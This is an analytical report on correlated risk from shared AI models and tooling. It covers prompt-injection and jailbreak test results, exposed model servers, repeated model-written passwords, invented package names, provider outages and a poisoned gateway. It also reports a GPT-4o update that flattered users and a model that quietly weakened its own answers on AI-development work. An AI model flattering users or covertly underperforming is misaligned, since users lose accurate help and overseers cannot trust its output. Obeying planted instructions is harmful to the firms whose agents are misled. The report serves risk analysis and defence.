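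Newer models differ widely in their resistance to the same attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, describes a test of 11 open models against one fixed, publicly known message planted in documents. In the first of two sets of tasks, the message succeeded 43% of the time on Inkling and never on Kimi K3. It succeeded 18% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Flash but never on its successor, V4.1 Flash, so a new version can remove a weakness in a model family. But a model that withstands a well-known message may still be vulnerable to a new one.

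Attacks made for a particular defense seem to carry over better between models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested web pages built to mislead agents running a small Qwen model on agents running two other open models behind the same defenses. The pages misled those agents 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 97% to 98% for the Qwen agents. The test used only pages that already worked, so the figures are little guide to how easy such pages are to make. The results suggest that firms with different models can still fail together if they rely on the same protective layer.

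### How a provider repairs a model

A software patch protects only the customers who install it. A company that runs its AI model on its own computers can change the model or the filters around it for every customer at once, so the share still exposed to an attack can fall from all to almost none in a day.

Until that day, all the customers are exposed together. Suppose an attack on a model comes one year in five, and half the time the provider blocks it before it reaches any customer, while the other half it breaches every customer. Each customer's $p$ is 10%, the same as in the earlier software example where half the firms had not patched when the exploit arrived, but $r$ is 1 instead of about 0.44. In practice $r$ would be lower, because some customers don't give their agents access to anything valuable, and the attacker still has to get the input to each customer.

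It is also not always clear that a repair has happened. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes warnings about software flaws, listed two inputs that got past the safety rules of several AI services. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the first worked on eight services and the second on seven, with almost the same wording on each. Counting the first as one input for eight services would give a score of 1/8, the lowest possible for a group of that size.

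CERT/CC had told most of the companies on March 6, seven weeks before publishing its notice, but told X, the maker of Grok, only 17 days before. According to the notice, various vendors had altered their services to prevent the attack. Of the seven companies listed, only DeepSeek had supplied a statement, in which it called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. Software notices normally name the safe versions so that customers can check their own, but customers of these AI services had nothing similar to check.

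A larger repair took place in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on June 12 the US government placed export controls on the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says the government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had identified. General access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

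The repair therefore reached everyone quickly once it was ready, but users had gone nearly three weeks without the model. The repair also caused Fable 5 to hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026), and some users complained within days that the model had become worse. A software patch can also break things, but it usually changes a few lines of code. A safeguard for a model has to separate harmful requests from similar-looking legitimate ones, so making it stricter tends to block useful work.

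The larger difference is that a patch can remove a software flaw completely, while blocking one input to a model may leave similar inputs working. In the second competition, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. One would expect this if a very large number of inputs work, although participants often reused a method that had worked, and the models did not change during the competition.

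Protection outside the model is easier to update. Reflection AI added a short standing instruction to its agent software, telling the model to treat document contents as data, not orders. On the first set of tasks, the known message's success rate on Inkling fell from 43% to 1%, with no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Angell and colleagues recommend separate filters that a provider can inspect and upgrade, because distillation can expose weaknesses in safeguards trained into the model itself. But a filter shared by many models is another common component, and the misleading web pages show how an attack on it can carry over from one model to another.

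None of these central repairs reaches a model that people have already downloaded. A developer can publish a better version of an open model, but each firm has to switch to it, as with a patch, and anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to do so again. Distilled models are even harder to repair, because the teacher model's developer may not know they exist.

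## Default settings in AI tools and in AI-written software

Outsiders can often misuse a firm's AI system without a clever input, because the software around the model by default lets in anyone who connects. Similar weak defaults exposed MongoDB databases and Snowflake accounts. Language models also create defaults through what they write. When different people ask a model for a password, a secret key or a useful code package, they often get the same answer, and everyone who accepts it has the same weakness.

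### Model servers and agents on the open internet

Ollama is a free program that lets people run open-weight models on their own computers. According to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), a new installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but it asks for no login. If the owner opens it to the internet, strangers can use the models on it, copy them and add their own. Later versions of MongoDB had the same defaults, which are safe until someone changes the connection setting.

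Scans give very different counts of how many owners have opened their Ollama servers to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted 175,108 reachable servers over 293 days, but more than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the sightings. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated a search that had found 1,139 servers in September 2025 and got more than 25,000 in April 2026, partly because the search service had become better at recognizing Ollama. A scan by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, 2026 covered 7,675 open servers. These counts are too inconsistent to show a trend. They also can't show what share of Ollama users have opened their servers, because nobody knows how many installations are closed.

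The evidence of harm is better. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 read the list of models on each of 7,675 open servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%). On 3,091 servers the list contained entries that looked like tags, and on 1,817 it contained models that somebody had fetched from a bare IP address. If outsiders did this without permission, these are breaches by the definition used here, though many owners may have lost little more than electricity and computing time. An intruder could do more on the 48% of servers in SentinelLABS' data that advertised the ability to call other programs or data sources.

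Similar tags on thousands of servers suggest that a few parties worked through the whole list, as the gangs did with MongoDB, though some of the tags may come from researchers. Rapid7's percentage is far above the 2% or less of customers hit in the Snowflake thefts, but the two aren't directly comparable because Rapid7's covers only servers that were already open.

A safe default can also disappear when another company builds on the program. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported that one way of installing NVIDIA's NemoClaw on Windows left Ollama reachable without a login. A malicious web page could have used this to plant lasting instructions in the model. Ollama's own default did not protect those users because NVIDIA's setup had replaced it.

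Many AI services besides Ollama also lack logins. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports a September count of 36,769 reachable AI services, only 2% of which had a standard web login. The count comes from Mysterium VPN, which sells security software.

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an AI agent that people install on their own machines to manage email, open files and run programs. It quickly became popular in January 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 installations reachable from the internet on January 31. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard found more than 40,000 soon afterwards. Bitdefender gives a figure of 135,000.

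Sources disagree about OpenClaw's default. Censys says it accepts connections only from its own machine, while Techzine and Bitdefender say it accepts them from the whole internet. Both could be true of different installations. SecurityScorecard found the exposed copies concentrated at large hosting companies, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reports as a sign that people were reusing insecure setups at scale. If OpenClaw ships closed to outside connections but a popular ready-made setup opens it, the effective default is whatever the writer of that setup chose.

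An OpenClaw installation that strangers can reach is also less exposed than an open Ollama server. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, most of the installations that Censys found still required an access token. The greater shared danger came from software flaws. OpenClaw's makers fixed several serious ones on January 29, but most of the installations in SecurityScorecard's data were running older versions. Bitdefender reports that tens of thousands of installations had links to previously breached infrastructure or known malicious addresses, but this doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

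### Permission given in advance

A default setting can be dangerous even on a computer that outsiders can't connect to. Cursor, an AI code editor, is a modified version of Microsoft's VS Code. VS Code has a feature called Workspace Trust that lets developers look through unfamiliar code safely (The Hacker News, 2025). Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) reports that Cursor ships with this feature off, so a project can run code on a developer's computer as soon as the developer opens its folder.

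Someone had raised the problem on GitHub, the code-sharing site, in November 2023. According to Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch*, the maintainer replied that the feature was off by default and that users could turn it on. Oasis found the same default almost two years later. The reply was correct, but Microsoft's experience with multi-factor authentication shows that few people turn on an optional protection, even when it is heavily promoted.

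Internet scans can't count these installations because the editor doesn't accept outside connections. Oasis and Imperva demonstrated the danger with projects they had built themselves, which doesn't prove that criminals have exploited the setting. An attacker has to get each victim to open a malicious project. The setting therefore raises each firm's own chance of a breach, $p$, but it raises the correlation between firms, $r$, only if many of them open the same malicious project at about the same time.

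Because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard, it spreads a weak default more widely than a single product would. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024 as a common way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. Developers write connectors, called MCP servers, that might read files, query a database or run commands. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes that MCP's designers mostly expected these servers to run locally or inside a trusted network, and that the specification doesn't require a login. The specification recommends an established sign-in method but leaves it optional, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reports that security mechanisms arrived only after companies had built MCP into working systems.

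Bitsight, a company that rates cyber risk, reported about 1,000 open MCP servers without access controls in December 2025. Censys reported 12,520 in May 2026, on 8,758 internet addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). The scanning methods differed, so the real growth may be well below twelvefold. In another scan, Knostic found 1,862 servers and checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. Techzine reported this as 1,862 servers without any login. If the 119 were a random sample, the true share would very probably be above 97%, so Techzine's figure would be nearly right.

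Some of these servers may be public on purpose, for instance to answer questions about a product's manual. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes far more dangerous ones, which require no authentication but store credentials for the systems behind them, so a stranger gets whatever access the server has. The scans counted exposed servers, not intrusions.

### Passwords and keys that models repeat

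In *Vibe Password Generation*, the AI security company Irregular reports asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The replies contained only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times. At that rate, two firms that each asked once would get the same password at least 13% of the time (0.36 × 0.36).

Password strength is usually measured in bits, with each extra bit doubling the guesses needed. Irregular puts a random 16-character password at about 98 bits but estimates only 27 for passwords generated by Claude, based on how often each character appears in each position. Even 27 bits overstates their strength across many users, because the estimate treats the positions as independent, while Claude often repeats the entire password. The most common one made up 36% of the sample.

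GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked secrets, extended the test to 40 models from 11 providers, with 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique, compared with 50% to 60% for the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The GPT-5 family never repeated a password, but its passwords still resembled each other, and in Irregular's test nearly all of GPT-5.2's began with the same letter. One four-character fragment appeared in passwords from four providers, on average 13% of the time, although it would almost never occur by chance.

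AI coding agents could avoid the problem by running an ordinary random password generator, but Irregular found that whether they do so depends on the version and the wording of the request. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, usually ran a generator when the user asked it to "generate" a password, but wrote the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Agents also choose passwords without being asked, for example while setting up a database, so the user may not know the password exists.

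To see how common such passwords are, GitGuardian used the 8,000 samples to build a statistical profile of each model. It then checked 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and classified about 28,000 of them (0.08%) as written by a model. GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread.

The 28,000 figure could be too high or too low. If the method wrongly flagged one human password in 1,200, false alarms would account for the whole figure, and GitGuardian gives no false-alarm rate. The company also set strict thresholds, which would miss some real cases. The sample comes from public code, where anyone can read the passwords, so the share among passwords that firms keep private may be quite different.

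A larger experiment found a similar pattern in secret keys. Many web applications use a secret key to sign the token that proves a user has logged in, so someone who knows the key can pass as an administrator. For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher had AI models write 20,656 applications. The same key appeared in 1,182 of them (5.7%), including applications written by different models. Each model also tended to reuse its own set of keys and test logins. The researcher attributes this to examples in the training data.

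If a criminal tried that key on all such applications one year in five, the shared-flaw formula would give each application a $p$ of about 1.1% and an $r$ of about 0.05. These values are close to those in the earlier software example, where 5% of firms had not installed a patch. Real figures would be lower, since nobody deployed these applications and a careful developer would replace the key first.

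The same study found fewer traditional flaws than the researcher had expected. Automated scanners reported many, but when the researcher checked a few dozen of the most serious reports by hand, only a handful were real. AI-written code may therefore make each project less likely to be breached through traditional flaws, while making the remaining flaws more similar across projects.

Other studies are less favorable. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports 434 exploitable flaws in AI-generated applications, with missing access checks and exposed secrets among the most common. GitGuardian found that code changes co-written by AI assistants were twice as likely to leak secrets, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. A leaked secret mostly raises $p$, since a key for one project exposes only that project.

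### Packages that don't exist

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there. AI models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), analyzed 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. When the researchers repeated 500 of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did. An attacker needs names that recur, because a name that a model invents only once won't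 reach any other users.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and the open-weight DeepSeek model was no worse than the others. Smaller models still do badly. The eight models tested in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), some of them very small, invented 24.7% of their Python packages. Letting them look up real packages first cut this to 11.5%.

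Invented package names matter most for correlated failure when different models share them. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names. These were only 4.6% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they accounted for 2,699 (42%) of the 6,363 times a model mentioned a nonexistent package. A company that switched to another provider would therefore avoid most of the invented names but still face much of the risk.

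About six months after the test, only 25 of the 2,282 names were in a registry. One of them had carried malicious code, which npm removed. For most of these packages, Churilov read only the registries' records, so the study can't show whether anyone installed the malicious one. The models also suggested 23 other names that had hosted malware in the past, and kept recommending them after the registries had removed the malware.

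Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, which made it possible to test whether publishing the names attracts attackers. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names was registered, compared with two of 101 similar unpublished names. The test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10%.

The low number of registrations is somewhat surprising, because the cost $C$ in the attacker's condition, $N \times u \times g > C$, is tiny. Publishing a package is free, and Churilov puts the cost of a study this size at about $1,160. Either the expected number of victims or the gain from each must also be small, or criminals have easier ways to make money. The registries also prevent some registrations by blocking some names and keeping others for their owners.

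An invented package name can also spread when people copy it. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido noticed AI tools recommending an npm package whose name combined the names of two real packages, and registered it before anyone else could. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* reports that the name reached 237 GitHub projects as people copied and modified instruction files for AI agents, and that agents tried to install the package. The model's mistake was a common cause, and the copying added contagion between projects.

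### A shared weakness with no supplier on record

After Heartbleed, a firm could ask each supplier whether a product contained the affected encryption library, which had a name, version numbers and maintainers who could publish a warning. A password that a model has given to thousands of people has none of these. No one issues a notice about it, and it doesn't appear in the firm's list of suppliers and software components.

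Records of who wrote the code seldom show that an AI model did. GitGuardian found about 8,700 code changes containing a password that it attributed to Anthropic's models, but only 41 named Claude as a co-author. The co-author note is optional, and people who paste a model's answer into a file leave no record of its source. GitGuardian's statistical profiles identified the right provider for 65% of test passwords and the right model for 55%, which is useful for research but too unreliable for an inventory of AI-written code.

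Each password also looks strong on its own. Popular strength calculators gave one of Claude's about 100 bits of entropy, and one estimated that guessing it would take centuries. The weakness becomes visible only when someone compares many passwords, and firms can't compare theirs with each other because they keep them secret. Irregular and Invicti instead generated large samples themselves.

An insurer with 1,000 policyholders could therefore check that they use different software and suppliers and still overlook a weakness that many share. If criminals exploited it, investigators would see only the method of attack in common among the victims, and would probably attribute the attacks to one active gang.

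This repetition is also a reason to doubt the earlier finding that AI-assisted coding reduces shared risk in Python projects. Projects with no library in common can still contain identical keys and package names, although this doesn't tell us how often the logic of their code contains the same flaw.

### Changing a default after release

Snowflake could change a setting for every account because it ran the service itself. Ollama's makers cannot do this for copies on other people's machines. Malware Patrol examined about 4,400 open Ollama servers and found only about 7% running the latest stable version, so a safer default in a new version would have reached few of them. Most of the exposed OpenClaw installations were also behind on updates, although a fix was available.

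SentinelLABS found that these scattered servers depend on a few developers. The same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, led every ranking, and 48% of the servers used the same format to compress models to fit on ordinary hardware. A flaw in how software handles that format could affect nearly half of the servers at once, and no single company could repair them all.

The setting in Cursor would be easier to fix, since one company makes the editor and could change the default in an update. Even a new version of the MCP standard would protect only the servers whose authors adopted it.

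The developer of a hosted model can change what it writes for all users at once, but the change applies only to new work. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code usually wrote passwords itself, whereas with Opus 4.6 it usually ran a proper generator when asked to generate one. Passwords and keys that the older model wrote stay in use until someone replaces them, and their owners may not know they have any.

Open models that people have already downloaded will keep writing the same passwords in new work. GitGuardian attributed 6,643 of the roughly 28,000 suspected passwords it found to Alibaba's Qwen models, more than to any other provider's models except Anthropic's.

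## Reliance on a few AI providers

Most businesses rely on a model hosted by its developer or a cloud company, so a stoppage or change can affect every customer at once. A downloaded model keeps working whatever happens to its developer.

### How concentrated business use is

The most quoted figures come from investors. Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 US companies for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025). It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models accessed through an *API*, the connection that lets one company's software call another's. OpenAI received 27%, Google 21% and all other providers 12%. The figures are a year old, and they favor Anthropic, which Menlo partly owns.

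If each firm relied on a single provider, and firms were divided among providers in proportion to those shares, two firms picked at random would share a provider about 28% of the time (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21²). If the providers fail independently and equally often, and each failure stops all of a provider's customers, the average correlation between two firms' failures, $r$, is also about 0.28. It was 0.19 in the earlier example of 100 firms split evenly among five products.

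Large firms mostly use more than one model. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% of their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier, mainly because different models were better at different jobs. But a firm that writes code with one provider's model and answers customers with another's has no backup for either job. It has a higher chance, $p$, that some part of its work stops than if it used one provider, and it shares a provider with more firms.

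Payment records avoid some of the problems of surveys. Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, has data from 70,000 businesses. Gizmodo's *Business Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than the older, cheaper Opus 4.8. Ramp has an interest in this subject too. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* lists it among the companies that now offer *model routing*, which sends each request to whichever model suits it, often a cheaper one.

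Routing easy tasks to other models may be reducing reliance on the largest providers. Sacra reports that developers increasingly replace expensive models with cheaper open ones for these tasks, and that the volume handled by Chinese models grew sevenfold between March and August 2026. Its evidence comes largely from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter's customers have already chosen not to depend on one provider, so they are a poor guide to how banks or hospitals use AI.

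### Where two brands meet

An AI product usually depends on several companies besides the one that sells it. One company develops the model, and another may run it. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models on their own clouds. A *gateway* is a program that passes requests on to many developers' models, so that programmers write their code only once. Connectors, such as the MCP servers described earlier, link the model to files and databases.

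Two products with different names can depend on the same provider at any of these layers. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, runs on a mix of models and recently added Claude Sonnet 5. A firm that buys Harvey for its lawyers and Claude for its programmers has two contracts, but a problem at Anthropic could disrupt both products.

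Rival model developers can also share a supplier. On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, had an outage that made the web versions of both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach. A database change had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize bots, making it too large for the software that read it. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours. Staff who kept Claude's website as a backup for ChatGPT's could have found both unavailable.

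If two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both will be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. A single three-hour outage that takes down both, like Cloudflare's, lasts about 14 times as long, so nearly all the remaining risk of losing both at once comes from what they share.

### An outage

On June 10, 2025, an operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from its network. The disruption lasted more than ten hours. OpenAI later reported that, at its peak, about a third of ChatGPT requests and a quarter of API requests failed. OpenAI's customers were not at fault, just as airlines were not at fault when CrowdStrike's update crashed their computers.

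At a failure rate of 25%, a firm that sent 100 requests in the worst hour had practically no chance of getting them all answered, so nearly every regular customer noticed. By the measure used for suppliers, the share of customers harmed and $r$ among them were both close to 1, although the harm was often only a delay.

An outage disrupts agents more than people who ask single questions, because an agent needs many replies in a row. If an agent needs 20 replies to finish a task and a quarter of requests fail independently, it finishes without an error 0.3% of the time. If it tries each request up to three times, it finishes 73% of the time. But these retries add about 31% more requests while the provider is short of working servers. When every customer's software retries, the failure rate rises for all of them, which adds some contagion to an outage that began as a common cause.

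### A model withdrawn overnight

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export-control order that it received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. All other Anthropic models stayed available.

The Fable shutdown probably did little damage. *Total Recall*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, judged it unlikely that many business teams suffered substantially, because most had not yet built anything on the new model. That is an analyst's opinion, not a measurement. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that British hospitals had been piloting the model, but gives no example of a service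 that stopped.

There is little data on what customers did next, and apparently none on how long they took to switch. Traffic on OpenRouter rose from about 29 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the week of June 9, which included the launch and the withdrawal, to about 32 trillion the week after. Anthropic's share of that traffic shrank during June, while the share of GLM, a Chinese family of open models, grew. This is consistent with developers switching quickly, but a new GLM version came out in the same week and would have won customers anyway.

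Optimizely, which runs a model gateway, told customers whose software requested Fable 5 by name to switch temporarily to another model. It suggested Opus 4.8 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would work without other changes to their requests. Optimizely's notice is undated and mentions a "usage-policy matter", so it may concern a different interruption. Both suggested replacements are Anthropic models, so they would protect a customer against losing one model but not against losing access to Anthropic.

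After the order ended, how soon customers regained access to Fable 5 depended on how they reached it. Anthropic restored the model first on its own services, on July 1, and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access through those clouds returned soon after.

The government's reason matters more for $r$ than how long the interruption lasted. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. But attacks that break one model often break others, so a government that withdraws a model for this reason could find grounds to withdraw several. Customers who had spread their work among American providers would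 then lose more than one of them. Forrester warns that moving to a foreign provider only exchanges one government's control for another's, though it still suggests using one as a backup.

Planned model withdrawals are far more common. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5", 2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's decision to remove that model from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on October 14, less than six months after launching it. OpenAI told users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists deadlines for customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including the shutdown of GPT-5 and o3. All of a model's users have to move by the same date, so any programs they forgot to update stop working at the same time. Snowflake faced the same problem with old passwords and gave its customers different dates.

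### A change that customers didn't choose

A provider can also change a model's behavior without changing its name. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28.

OpenAI said afterwards that it had not announced the change because it expected it to be subtle. Its automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Customers who used the model to check a contract or a budget would have had weaker checks for about four days, all at the same time and without knowing it. Nobody has measured how many bad decisions followed.

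Which customers got the update depended on a default setting. People who opened ChatGPT got the current version automatically. Software that uses the API can instead request a dated version, which OpenAI does not change, so a firm that had done this would have kept the older behavior. The firm will have to switch when OpenAI retires that version, but it can test the replacement first.

Anthropic made a change to Fable 5 that it intended customers not to see. When the model detected work on building advanced AI models, it quietly limited its own abilities, according to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government*. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It disclosed the practice in the model's published documentation, and *One Fable Was Capped, Thousands Will Bloom* reports that it later apologized.

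The limits affected so few organizations that they can hardly have caused correlated failures. A customer couldn't have checked the estimate, though, because a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. Fable 5's other safeguard, which passed sessions to Opus 4.8, was easier to notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, while the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded it in 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly on scientific questions. The two figures count different things, and a firm that does scientific work should expect a higher share of handovers than the average customer.

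### A poisoned gateway

LiteLLM, a free gateway maintained by BerriAI, lets a program call more than a hundred models in the same way. Many firms adopt gateways like this to make changing providers easier. The gateway therefore often holds the secret keys to all of a firm's AI accounts.

On March 24, 2026, intruders published two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. In its security notice, LiteLLM's developer, BerriAI, linked the theft of its publishing credentials to an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner it ran while preparing releases. The intruders had moved from one supplier to the next, and LiteLLM became a shared cause of theft among its users.

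Version 1.82.8 was worse because its malicious code ran whenever Python started on the affected computer, even if no program was using LiteLLM. A mistake also made the code start copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, found the code while investigating one of these crashes. A connector in the code editor Cursor depended on LiteLLM and had automatically fetched the newest version, without McMahon choosing to install it.

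PyPI blocked the two versions within hours. BerriAI said that anyone who had installed or upgraded the package from PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day might be affected. Users of its official ready-made image were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components. As with the SolarWinds back door, updating quickly put users at risk.

The number of victims is uncertain. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it examined, but these were only possible victims, and most had no reason to install a new copy in those few hours. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed a breach and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected, though it had some reason to emphasize that others were affected too.

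Using LiteLLM as a gateway canceled part of the benefit of having several providers. If a firm's main provider went down, LiteLLM could send the firm's requests to another, but attackers who got into LiteLLM could steal the keys to all the providers at once. So a gateway can lower $p$ for outages while raising both $p$ and $r$ for breaches.

### What insurers and financial authorities say

In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on these risks, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the two mechanisms identified in that report. *Concentration* means that organizations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption reaches all of them. *Correlation* means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic.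 Both would raise $r$ as used here, so Zurich's "correlation" is narrower than the statistical term.

The report sorts risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The examples in this table are illustrations and don't come from Zurich.

| Zone | What it covers | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover | One shop's chatbot quotes a wrong price |
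| 2 | Identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once | The June 2025 outage at OpenAI, or the LiteLLM theft |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability | Bad advice from a model that had become too agreeable |
| 4 | Systemic risks whose size and causes people can hardly determine in advance | Passwords that a model has given to thousands of unconnected firms |

Zurich's evidence is opinion, gathered by St. Gallen researchers who interviewed 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives, between July and September 2026. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. The large event the study points to, the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, had no direct connection with AI. The study's account of concentration fits past events, including the outages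 and the LiteLLM theft. Laboratory studies of shared errors support its account of correlation, but a wave of losses at separate firms from the same kind of model error is still hypothetical.

Zurich suggests watching the insurance market for signs that the risk is becoming unmanageable, such as higher premiums, lower limits and more exclusions. By that test there was little alarm in the summer. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, and were not adding exclusions. This may be reassuring, or insurers may be taking on the risk before they can measure it. A report by Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, and Armilla, which sells AI insurance, leans toward the second view. Asia Insurance Review quotes its advice that underwriters check how many of their customers depend on the same models.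 Both companies would gain from more demand for specialist cover.

The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms in 2024 about every kind of AI, not only foundation models. The three most often named model providers received 44% of all mentions of model providers, up from 18% in 2022. For cloud providers, the top three received 73% of mentions. Each mention counts equally, whether the provider runs one minor tool or a bank's fraud checks.

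The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that AI could make the financial system more vulnerable by increasing dependence on a few outside suppliers. It also warned that institutions using the same models and data might buy and sell at the same time. The board said that a lack of data made the use of AI hard to monitor.

Supervisors have focused more on cloud companies than on model developers. In November 2025 the European Union's financial supervisors published their first list of technology suppliers that they consider critical to banks and insurers and would oversee directly. The 19 suppliers included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare.

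### How easily a firm can swap models

Switching foundation models is much easier than replacing an operating system or a payroll supplier. A large company takes years to replace an operating system because programs written for one system must be adapted to run on another. Changing payroll suppliers means moving employees' records, tax histories and bank details, and customers often wait for a new tax year to do it. Models receive and return text, and most providers accept requests in similar formats. With a gateway, a programmer may need to change only the model's name.

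Matching the quality of an old model's work takes longer than getting a first answer from a new one. Forrester notes that models behave differently, so a plan to switch between them requires changes to the software's design. Executives surveyed by Andreessen Horowitz said agents were making it harder to switch because their companies had spent months adjusting instructions and safeguards to one model. In a 2025 Menlo Ventures survey, only 11% of companies had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing provider.

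Those low numbers may reflect customers' satisfaction rather than difficulty switching. A firm has little reason to leave a provider that releases a better model every few months. Frequent model retirements also give customers practice at switching, because a company that has built tests for moving from GPT-5.5 to its successor can run the same tests on a rival's model.

Switching providers doesn't recover data that the old one already has. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, which it says helps it find and stop attacks on the model's safeguards. A breach in that period could expose the data of a customer who had left the week before. Payroll suppliers usually hold far more data and keep it for years.

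A single firm can therefore replace a model more easily than an operating system or a payroll supplier, at least for simple work. It is much less clear that all of a large provider's customers could switch on the same day. If a provider with 40% of the market stopped and its customers moved to the other providers in proportion to their market shares, each remaining provider would need to handle about 1.67 times its usual load. This treats Menlo's spending shares as shares of traffic, which is only roughly right, but few companies keep enough spare capacity to handle two thirds more than their usual load.

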